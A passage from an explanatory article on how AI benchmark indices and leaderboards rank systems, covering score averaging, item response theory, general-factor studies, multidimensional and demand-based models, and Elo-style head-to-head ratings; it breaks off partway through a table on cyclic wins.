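Count one win each time a system outranks another on a test. At first X and Y have 10 wins each. After W joins, Y has 19 and X has 16, although X and Y are in the same order as before on every test. Y gained more because W trails it on all nine tests and trails X on only six. (The three original systems also form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, if one goes by which of two systems wins on more tests.)

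An average of scores avoids this problem, because adding W does not change the scores of X and Y. But the average depends on how far each test spreads the systems out. Suppose someone replaces half of the mathematics questions given to systems A, B and C with four-option questions whose answer key is random. Every system's expected score on those is 25%, so A's mathematics score falls from 60 to 42.5 and B's from 75 to 50. B is still better at mathematics, but the gap has halved, and with equal weights A now leads B by 61.25 to 60, with C still last.

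Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could affect seven real leaderboards that averaged scores and eleven that combined ranks. The more the tests in a leaderboard disagreed, the more an irrelevant change could alter the final ranking. Their results describe the worst case because they searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary updates should have less effect. Still, the results show that adding unusual tests to an index, which makes it more representative of what AI systems do, also makes the ranking depend more on details that have nothing to do with capability.

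Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real tests may disagree in more regular ways. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points to one such pattern, called single-peakedness, in HELM's results on MMLU subjects. Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be placed in a line so that each test ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. When rankings have this pattern, majority voting across the tests can't produce a cycle.

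### What a one-dimensional model rules out

The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index implies more than a weighted average does. It gives a system's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope, and σ is an increasing function. If α is positive, a system with higher ability than its rival has a higher expected score on every benchmark, though the gap may be much wider on some benchmarks than on others.

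An IRT index gives each system one ability value, so it cannot predict that A will beat B at coding and lose to B at mathematics. If the data contain both results, the index must treat at least one of them as an error. Any such reversal must be either noise, which would disappear with enough repeated tests, or an interaction that the model leaves out.

The number of questions helps to distinguish between these explanations. If the mathematics test has 30 questions, the typical chance error in the gap between systems scoring 60% and 75% is about 12 percentage points, so B's 15-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the error is about two points, too small for luck to be a plausible cause of the lead.

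Differences in how benchmarks mark answers can also reverse the order of two systems, and adding questions does not remove those differences. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and identify the group behind an attack. The benchmarks ranked the same 10 models quite differently. On severity rating, their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.29, which means they put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The benchmarks also differed in how they extracted answers from the models' text and whether they accepted alternative names for an attacker. Some apparent specialisation may therefore come from the marking software.

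### How closely benchmarks agree

If one-dimensional IRT were exactly right and there were no noise, all benchmarks would rank the systems identically. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 15 benchmarks, requiring at least five models in common for every pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

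These correlations are high, but they still allow many pairs of systems to change order from one benchmark to another. If scores on both benchmarks followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that they ordered about 77% of pairs the same way. The figure would be about 80% for two benchmarks in the same category and 75% for two in different categories. A mathematics benchmark is thus nearly as good a guide to the order on a coding benchmark as another coding benchmark is. This supports the use of a general index, although even two coding benchmarks would order roughly one pair in five differently.

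Principal component analysis can summarise the individual correlations. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling in missing scores with estimates from models with similar results. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and of similar size. Researchers call it a general factor because a system that does well on it does well on nearly all the benchmarks.

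The second component was much weaker, barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". These Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. But it shows how two developers' systems can be equal in general capability and still swap ranks when an index adds more office tasks or more mathematics.

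Researchers have found a general factor in much larger samples too. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, using 12 tests. They cut 3,862 models to 591 because many were near copies of each other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The models came from a Hugging Face leaderboard that closed in March 2025 and are now far behind the frontier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, included better-known systems, but only 19 of them had results on all five of his main tests.

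Two studies use tests from the Artificial Analysis website. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten of the tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a copy of the site's leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

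| Source | Systems | Tests | Method | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | about 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | principal components | 79% |

All of these shares are higher than Epoch's, and higher than the 40 to 50% that psychologists typically find in tests of people. They aren't strictly comparable, because principal components divide up all the variation in the scores, whereas factor analysis first removes the variation unique to each test. A percentage of the shared variance is therefore a percentage of a smaller total. The choice of tests probably matters more. Krakauer's five are text-based tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.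 Epoch's set also includes video, spatial puzzles and computer use, which may depend on abilities that the text tests don't require.

The number of dimensions is even less certain than the first dimension's share. Zhu kept only one factor, because the second was weaker than chance could produce in a table of that size. Kearns applied the same kind of check and kept five. Part of the difference is due to sample size. Chance patterns are much smaller among Kearns's 4,395 models than among Zhu's 96 entries, so a weak but real second dimension is easier to detect. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, but Zhu says it used a more generous rule for keeping them.

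The result also depends on the assumed curve relating scores to ability. Kearns found one dominant factor when he assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When he instead assumed an S-curve and allowed for lucky guesses, he found two factors of similar size, with 41% and 37% of the shared variance. A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 92%. So neither the number of factors nor a high share for the first one is a fixed property of AI systems.

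### Systems of different ages and sizes

Buyers rarely choose between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but most of the studies above mix old and new systems. Mixing them makes benchmarks look more consistent than they are for current rivals. Four invented systems show the effect.

| System | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| P (2023) | 20 | 30 |
| Q (2023) | 30 | 20 |
| R (2026) | 80 | 90 |
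| S (2026) | 90 | 80 |

The two tests rank P and Q in opposite orders, and do the same with R and S. But both place the 2026 systems far above the 2023 systems, so the rank correlation across all four is 0.6 and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance. Someone who saw only the 97% would conclude that a single number describes these systems almost perfectly, but that number would be useless for choosing between R and S.

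In the cybersecurity results in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, one component accounted for 95% of the variance across all the tasks, but the model rankings from two benchmarks on the same subject agreed poorly. A large share of variance reflects big differences between strong and weak systems, while the order can depend on small differences between systems ranked next to each other.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

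Size has a similar effect to age. Large models tend to do better than small ones on most tests, so a sample with a wide range of sizes will show high correlations between tests. To adjust for size, Kearns fitted an S-curve for each of the 19 sets of puzzles, predicting a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, whose count is the usual measure of size). He then subtracted the predicted scores and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of puzzle sets became slightly negatively correlated.

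A correlation of 0.48 is still well above zero, so among models of the same size, those that were unusually good at one kind of puzzle tended to be good at others. But assuming a bell curve as before, the share of pairs of models in the same order falls from about 73% to 67%. Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in this kind of study is largely a stand-in for size.

Developers of leading systems rarely publish their parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Dates alone accounted for about half of the differences between systems on the first factor. After he removed the date trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is imprecise, partly because he had only 96 entries, and the 95% interval for the drop includes zero. When he kept only one entry per model, the drop was 24 percentage points. Zhu recommends comparing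 systems released at around the same time. He also found that several factors predicted a missing score better than one index did, at least with the methods that fitted the data best.

Krakauer's correction gave a similar result on older systems. Removing a straight-line trend over time reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. He also analysed shorter periods separately on four of the tests. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four models released after that, when the first reasoning models appeared. He takes this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that the last figure is weak evidence. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would give the first component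 a large share.

Newer and larger systems are better, and an index that tracks progress has to reflect this, so these corrections do not show that the general factor is an illusion. But the index's usefulness for choosing between rival systems depends on how much benchmarks still agree after this shared improvement is removed.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) measured how rankings become less reliable as systems' scores get closer. Its method, BenchPress, predicts a model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken from its scores on others. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions gave the correct order 92.1% of the time. With a minimum gap of two points, this fell to 88.0%. The second figure includes all the pairs from the first, so accuracy for gaps between two and five points must be lower than 88%. Many of the comparisons that journalists write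 about involve even smaller gaps.

### One underlying ability, or everything improved at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a system does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves the system at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, many separate abilities each need their own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on all of them.

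Past AI systems include both narrow and general ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents and coding and its models were not equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if general improvement were enough, although such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

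To tell the explanations apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its results correlate with the general factor. If developers have never worked on the skill, a strong correlation would be evidence for the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best systems do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample.

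Haznitrama and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one, but with a different aim. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating oneself, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, but the general factor did not fully explain the test scores. Several models that did well on text versions of a task did much worse on image versions. Only ten models took the tests, and some were much stronger overall than others, so the objection to correlations across years also applies here.

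Other evidence comes from giving every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model further on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. They did this with 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks.

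When the models were tested as released, the average Kendall's τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After equal preparation, the average τ was 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics tests had disagreed almost as much as tests on different subjects, but their τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After preparation, the first component accounted for 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) later brought the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together without using any practice questions from the benchmarks.

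These results suggest that many reversals between benchmarks come from what developers chose to train on, and that models have a more general underlying potential. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among models not trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text did better on the benchmarks after preparation, as the deep explanation would predict. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, so the common dimension may again be mostly size. The benchmarks were also mainly multiple-choice tests, which are very different from the long tasks on which developers now compete.

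Comparing systems after equal preparation also measures their potential, which matters to a company that plans to train an open model on its own documents but is not what most readers of an index want to know. The Artificial Analysis index and the ECI describe systems as their developers release them, including the effects of uneven training. A company that will use a system as released needs to know which one is better at the job now. If the ranking reverses because one developer trained for that job and another did not, the reversal still matters to that company.

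## Models that let skills and tasks interact

A one-dimensional equation has to treat a reversal between coding and mathematics as an error. A model can predict the reversal if it gives each system more than one ability. The standard model of this kind is multidimensional item response theory (multidimensional IRT), in which each system has an ability for each skill and each test has a weight for each skill. For two skills the equation is

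expected score = σ(w₁a + w₂b − D)

where a and b are the system's abilities, w₁ and w₂ are the test's weights, D is its difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Psychologists call the weights loadings. They also replace the slope, since a test with large weights separates strong systems from weak ones sharply.

Suppose system A has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics, and system B has 1 in coding and 3 in mathematics. A coding test gives coding a weight of 1 and mathematics a weight of 0.25, and its difficulty is 2.5. A's expected score is σ(3 + 0.25 − 2.5), or 68%, and B's is σ(1 + 0.75 − 2.5), or 32%. On a mathematics test with the weights swapped, A gets 32% and B gets 68%. A model that gives each system only one ability number could not produce both results.

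### Whether one skill can make up for another

This equation adds the skills together before applying the S-curve, so a surplus in one skill can make up for a shortage in another. Models with this property are called compensatory. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. A system that is good at recognising voices can still identify the person when the picture is bad.

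In many tasks, strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. A system that has to read figures off a scanned invoice and add them up will fail if it can't read the scan, however good its arithmetic is. For such tasks, a non-compensatory model calculates a separate chance of success for each skill and multiplies them. The table compares the two forms for a task that needs skills a and b equally.

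| Abilities (a, b) | Compensatory: σ(a + b − 4) | Non-compensatory: σ(a − 2) × σ(b − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4, 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 6, 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3, 3 | 88% | 53% |

The figures on the right are lower partly because two things have to go well instead of one, so comparisons are more useful within each column than across them. The compensatory form gives the balanced system (2, 2) and the lopsided system (4, 0) the same chance of success, while the non-compensatory form gives the balanced system more than twice the lopsided system's chance. Raising the lopsided system's strong skill from 4 to 6 adds 38 percentage points to its chance under the compensatory form and about one under the non-compensatory form. With b at 0, its non-compensatory chance can't exceed 12%, however high a is.

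A weighted average of test scores is also compensatory. A system with 90% in coding and 10% in mathematics gets the same equally weighted total as a system with 50% in both. That total suits a user when half their tasks need only coding and half need only mathematics, but it misleads a user whose every task needs both. The gap between the average score and the chance of completing a task grows with the number of skills the task needs. For example, a system with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements meets all ten only 35% of the time.

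### A version of the Epoch index with four axes

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, published a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with four abilities per system. It wanted to put people on the same scale as AI systems, and a single axis could not fit the scores of both. Average people solve nearly everything on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, but highly skilled people from other fields score only 22% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, slightly less than guessing among its four options would give. Many AI systems do badly on the puzzles and well on the science. Placing people above those systems on a single axis would mispredict the science scores, and placing them below would mispredict the puzzle scores. The Lab's own one-dimensional index avoids the problem by leaving out eight tests that people find easy.

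The four-axis version keeps those tests. Its equation is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − D)

where g is the score that guessing would earn, 25% on a four-option test. None of the weights can be negative. Nine groups of people, from average individuals to committees of experts, take part as if they were additional systems. The fit produces four unnamed axes, and the Lab named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it almost exclusively.

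| Axis | Some benchmarks that define it | Best AI systems compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath, the WMDP chemistry and biology questions | above all nine groups |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | about level with skilled non-specialists |
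| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | unknown, because nobody has run current systems on the tests that define it |

The axis names imply more than the tests measure. On the WMDP chemistry questions, people with a doctorate in the field score 43% and the best AI system scores 81%. The Lab itself interprets such tests as rewarding recall of facts from across a whole field, which is different from doing research.

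The four axes predict scores much better than one axis. The Lab compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the probability density a model would assign to each score if it were fitted without that score. The measure, called the expected log predictive density, is the sum of the natural logarithms of these densities. A gain of one unit on a single score means that the model assigned it about 2.7 times the density.

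| Version | Shortfall from the final model, in natural-log units | Did separate runs find the same axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Four axes, both ordering assumptions | – | yes |
| Four axes, no ordering assumptions | 107 ± 18 | no |
| Three axes, both ordering assumptions | 191 ± 14 | no |
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | only one axis to find |

The first three axes gave most of the improvement. The one-axis model in this comparison also had to fit the human results and the puzzles that the Lab normally leaves out of its one-dimensional index. A single axis fits these data worst, so the gain could be smaller in a comparison of AI systems alone.

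### What it took to get a stable answer

The ordering assumptions in the table were necessary because multidimensional IRT has an additional identification problem. A one-dimensional scale can be shifted and stretched without changing any prediction, but with several dimensions the axes can also be rotated. A and B from the earlier example could each be described by the sum of its abilities and its lead in coding over mathematics, which gives (4, 2) for A and (4, −2) for B. With suitably changed weights, these numbers predict exactly the same scores, but the axes now represent "general ability" and "leaning towards coding". The ban on negative weights excludes this description, because the mathematics test would need a negative weight on the second axis, but it doesn't exclude every alternative.

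Sparse data makes the abilities even harder to estimate. Only 6% of the cells in the Lab's score matrix were filled, and the Lab had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. When it ran the fit repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs converged on two different sets of axes.

The Lab therefore added two assumptions. It required better-qualified groups of people to be at least as good on every axis, so that a domain expert could never fall below a skilled generalist. It also assumed that each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, had probably improved on the previous one, and by more if more time had passed, though the data could outweigh this assumption. The runs still disagreed about the axes with only the human ordering, but agreed once both assumptions were included. Going by the table, the assumptions made the predictions only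 slightly more accurate, but they were needed to identify the axes.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. They put people 2.7 units lower on average on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on the fluid-intelligence axis. As a result, these four runs put the best AI systems below average people on visual and abstract puzzles, while the other six put them above. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't imply a 60% probability that the best systems are ahead, because the solution a run finds can depend on where it starts. The four-axis index therefore gives fairly firm evidence that current systems have different strengths from people, but it doesn't show whether they have overtaken the average person at puzzles.

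The Lab also tried the non-compensatory form, but the fit never converged. A mixture of the two forms converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These results are weak evidence that AI tasks are compensatory, because the fit used total scores on whole benchmarks. A total mixes questions that need different skills in different combinations, so it may not reveal whether a single question needs all of its skills at once.

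### One factor by one test, several by another

The Lab's four axes depend partly on having people in the data. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu asked a similar question about AI systems alone, using his 96 leaderboard entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve, which he calls economic, stand in for paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. He tested in two ways whether these four measure anything that a general index misses.

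Zhu tested how many dimensions stand out from chance. Each possible dimension has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, on a scale where each of the twelve benchmarks contributes 1, for a total of 12. To see how large eigenvalues get by chance, he generated random tables of the same size. The first dimension in the real data had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data rarely exceeded. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, less than a single benchmark contributes and well below its threshold of 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own, even after he removed the trend over time.

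When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks did load on the same one. So did a test of factual knowledge and a second, harder set of terminal tasks that he had not classed as economic. The factors were also strongly correlated, so he treats this pattern as a hypothesis for later work.

Zhu tested prediction by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other eleven. When GDPval is hidden, for example, one method summarises each system's eleven remaining scores by their average, and another by three factor scores. A regression of GDPval on the summary is fitted to four-fifths of the systems, then used to predict GDPval for the remaining fifth. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the systems to be predicted, so that their results could not leak into the prediction.

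The average alone explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, using the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the average. The gain was almost the same (0.038) with only one entry per model. For τ²-Bench alone, the interval for the gain included zero.

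The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average index did, with an average gain of 0.048. The index was therefore missing something about the whole set of benchmarks, not just the economic ones. The experiment also did not show that the economic benchmarks form a separate group, because the eleven benchmarks used to predict each one included the other three. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

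Both of his results can be true because the two tests have different standards. A real but small second dimension can easily fail the structural rule in a table of only 96 rows because its eigenvalue doesn't stand out. The same dimension can still repeatedly reduce errors on systems that weren't used to fit the regression, which is all the predictive test requires. Retaining only one factor therefore doesn't prove that one number contains all the useful information.

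Part of the gain may also come simply from how the benchmarks are weighted. A regression on three factor scores amounts to a weighted sum of the eleven benchmarks, with weights that suit the hidden one, while the plain average always weights all eleven equally. The comparison is relevant to multidimensional IRT, whose central idea is to let each test weight skills differently, but its baseline was a simple average rather than the best possible single index.

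The advantage appeared only with ridge regression and elastic net, two methods that fit a weighted sum while keeping the weights small. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. The tree methods had larger errors to begin with, and Zhu's plan had not specified which method would decide the result. Decision trees repeatedly split the data into smaller groups, so with fewer than 100 systems they have little chance to learn how three inputs combine. The gain from several dimensions is real but modest, and it requires a method that can learn from little data.

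### Rating the task before any system attempts it

IRT estimates what a test demands from the results of the systems that took it. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) instead rates the questions directly, using rubrics that Zhou and colleagues wrote for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and volume of work. Each rubric runs from 0 to 5 and above. Difficulty is meant to rise steeply between levels, so that a group would need about 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one of them succeeds at level 3, and about 10,000 at level 4.

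GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, who had first settled their own differences on a sample. This gives each question a list of 18 numbers, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a "demand profile".

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's abilities on the same scales. For logical reasoning, for example, they take the questions whose demand for logical reasoning is at least as high as any other demand, and plot how the system's success rate falls as that demand rises. The system's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so an ability of 4 means about an even chance of success at level 4.

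The profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems typically have demands of 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems have demands of around 4 and 5. Someone could cite the first score as proof that the model can reason, or the second as proof that it can't. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model scores slightly lower on it (59.1% compared with 61.8%) because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which the model lacks.

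Ratings of this kind also show which abilities a benchmark measures. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions vary most usefully in how much attention they demand, because the system has to find the relevant figures in the material it is given. None of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined measured exactly the abilities its designers claimed.

The ADeLe Team uses this to argue against the ECI and against factor analysis. IRT abilities and difficulties shift when the set of systems or benchmarks changes. Factor analysis cannot find a capability that every system in the sample has, or that every system lacks, because it causes no differences between them. This is a good reason to distrust a count of factors as a list of what AI systems can do. ADeLe also depends partly on its sample. Few questions involve only one demand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge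 that their ability estimates depend on how the demands occur together in their collection.

The main test of ADeLe is whether it can predict a model's success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the demand ratings, a nineteenth input for how hard a question is to guess, and the model's past successes and failures. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model solves gets a higher forecast than one it fails. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

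In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, the average AUROC was about 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks held out of the training data, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks held out. The forecasts were also well calibrated, with predicted and actual success rates differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. A system's average score is a weak baseline because it gives every question the same chance of success, which makes its AUROC exactly 0.5. An IRT model that includes each question's difficulty would do better, but only on questions that other systems have already taken.

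The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have long since overtaken. The collection has very few questions at level 5 or above, so a current system's ability would be too high to measure on several scales. It also contains no long agentic tasks, on which the leading systems now differ most.

### When one number predicts as well

The compensatory model with many abilities gives exactly the same predictions as the model with one in two cases. The first is when every test weighs the skills in the same proportions, say two parts coding (a) to one part mathematics (b). Then only the combination 2a + b matters, and that combination is a single ability, though the tests can still differ in difficulty and slope. The second is when all the systems have the same profile and differ only in overall strength. Real data never meet either condition perfectly, but a set of systems from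 widely different years comes close to the second, unless the score matrix also includes people.

Adding dimensions leaves fewer scores to estimate each unknown. The one-dimensional fit that introduced the ECI's method in 2025 had about five scores for each unknown. A four-axis fit of the same scores would have four abilities for every system and four weights and a difficulty for every benchmark, for a total of 906 unknowns with about one and a half scores each. More scores per system would help, and so would a better spread of tests, since a hundred scores on mathematics benchmarks are little help in estimating a system's ability to operate a computer.

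Results for single questions are far more plentiful. Zhou and colleagues point out that one odd item among 50 can distort an ability estimate, but they had over 16,000 questions for each model, enough to compare simpler and richer predictors directly. The figures below are average AUROCs, with stronger models weighted more heavily.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
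| All 19 inputs, random forest | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broader categories, random forest | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most informative inputs, random forest | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All 19 inputs, simple weighted sum | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing only, random forest | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Using nineteen inputs instead of six improves the forecasts by about 0.03 on familiar tasks and hardly at all on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues picked the six after seeing which inputs had mattered most, so six chosen in advance would probably have done worse, and the best inputs differed between families of models. The method of combining the demands mattered as much as their number. A forest with six inputs beat a weighted sum of all nineteen, because a forest can represent demands that interact or that matter only above a certain level. Zhu found the opposite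 with decision trees, most likely because Zhu had data on only 96 systems, while Zhou and colleagues had thousands of questions per system.

Zhou and colleagues also used the same data to test a formula that needs no training. It calculates a chance of success on each scale from the gap between ability and demand, then averages the chances. With an ordinary average, strengths fully offset weaknesses. With a geometric average, which multiplies the chances and takes a root, one very low chance greatly lowers the result. For the balanced and lopsided systems in the first table, the ordinary average gives 50% to both, and the geometric average gives 50% and 32%. A formula in between, which would give the lopsided system 37%, had the best AUROC, at 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric one. The differences are small, but they suggest that strengths make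 up for weaknesses only in part, so a compensatory index will tend to overrate a lopsided system on tasks that need all of its skills.

The single number is hard to improve on for predicting how a system will do on a broad mixture of tasks like those in the index. Zhu's plain average explained 77% of the variation in benchmarks it had not included, and it needs no assumptions about axes. The single number is also safer for a new system with only half a dozen published scores, because estimating four separate abilities from so few would be mostly guesswork. The richer models are worth the extra effort if the intended tasks have an unusual mix of demands, or if the candidates have clearly different profiles and have been tested on enough separate questions to measure the difference.

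## Head-to-head ratings and cycles of wins

In the models described so far, each system works through its tasks alone. For direct contests between two systems, such as those on Arena, publishers usually compute ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on rating AI agents that operate computers, traces the model to Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and to Bradley and Terry, who developed it independently. On the scale familiar from chess, it is

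chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. This is the S-curve of item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 25-point lead over eighth-placed Claude Fable 5.2 in Arena's ranking from late November 2026 implies that Gemini should win about 54% of their contests, counting a tie as half a win.

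Arpad Elo's chess system uses this equation to update ratings after every game. It multiplies the difference between the actual and expected results by a fixed number, often 16 or 32. A player rated 1500 has a 36% chance against one rated 1600. With a multiplier of 32, the weaker player gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, for a win, and the stronger player loses the same number. Arena instead fits all the votes at once, as described in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Arena finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, and sets the zero point by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

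Under the equation, odds multiply along a chain of contests, which is a strict form of transitivity. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, then A must beat C six times as often as it loses, or 86% of the time. The ratings imply this figure even if A and C have never been compared directly.

Ratings also assume a stable mix of prompts, and that mix affects the order of the systems much as weights affect an average. If system A wins 70% of its contests with system B on coding and 40% on casual conversation, A gets the higher rating only if more than a third of the prompts are about coding. Elo ratings contain no information about tasks, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out, so they can't show which kind of prompt produced the wins.

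The pool of opponents also has to be stable. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fit matches these totals regardless of which opponents the wins came against, so a system that does unusually well against one rival gains points whenever that rival plays more often.

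If the assumptions hold, the ratings fully summarize how often each system beats each other one, but they measure nothing else. A 100-point gap can separate two poor systems or two excellent ones, and if all the systems in a pool improve equally, the gaps stay the same. A narrow win also counts as much as a large one. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), twelve language models played 50 strategy games for chips. A ranking by average margin and a Bradley–Terry ranking by wins had a correlation of only 0.77, because models that often won by a little placed higher in the ranking by wins.

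### Three systems in a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

| Chance of beating | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
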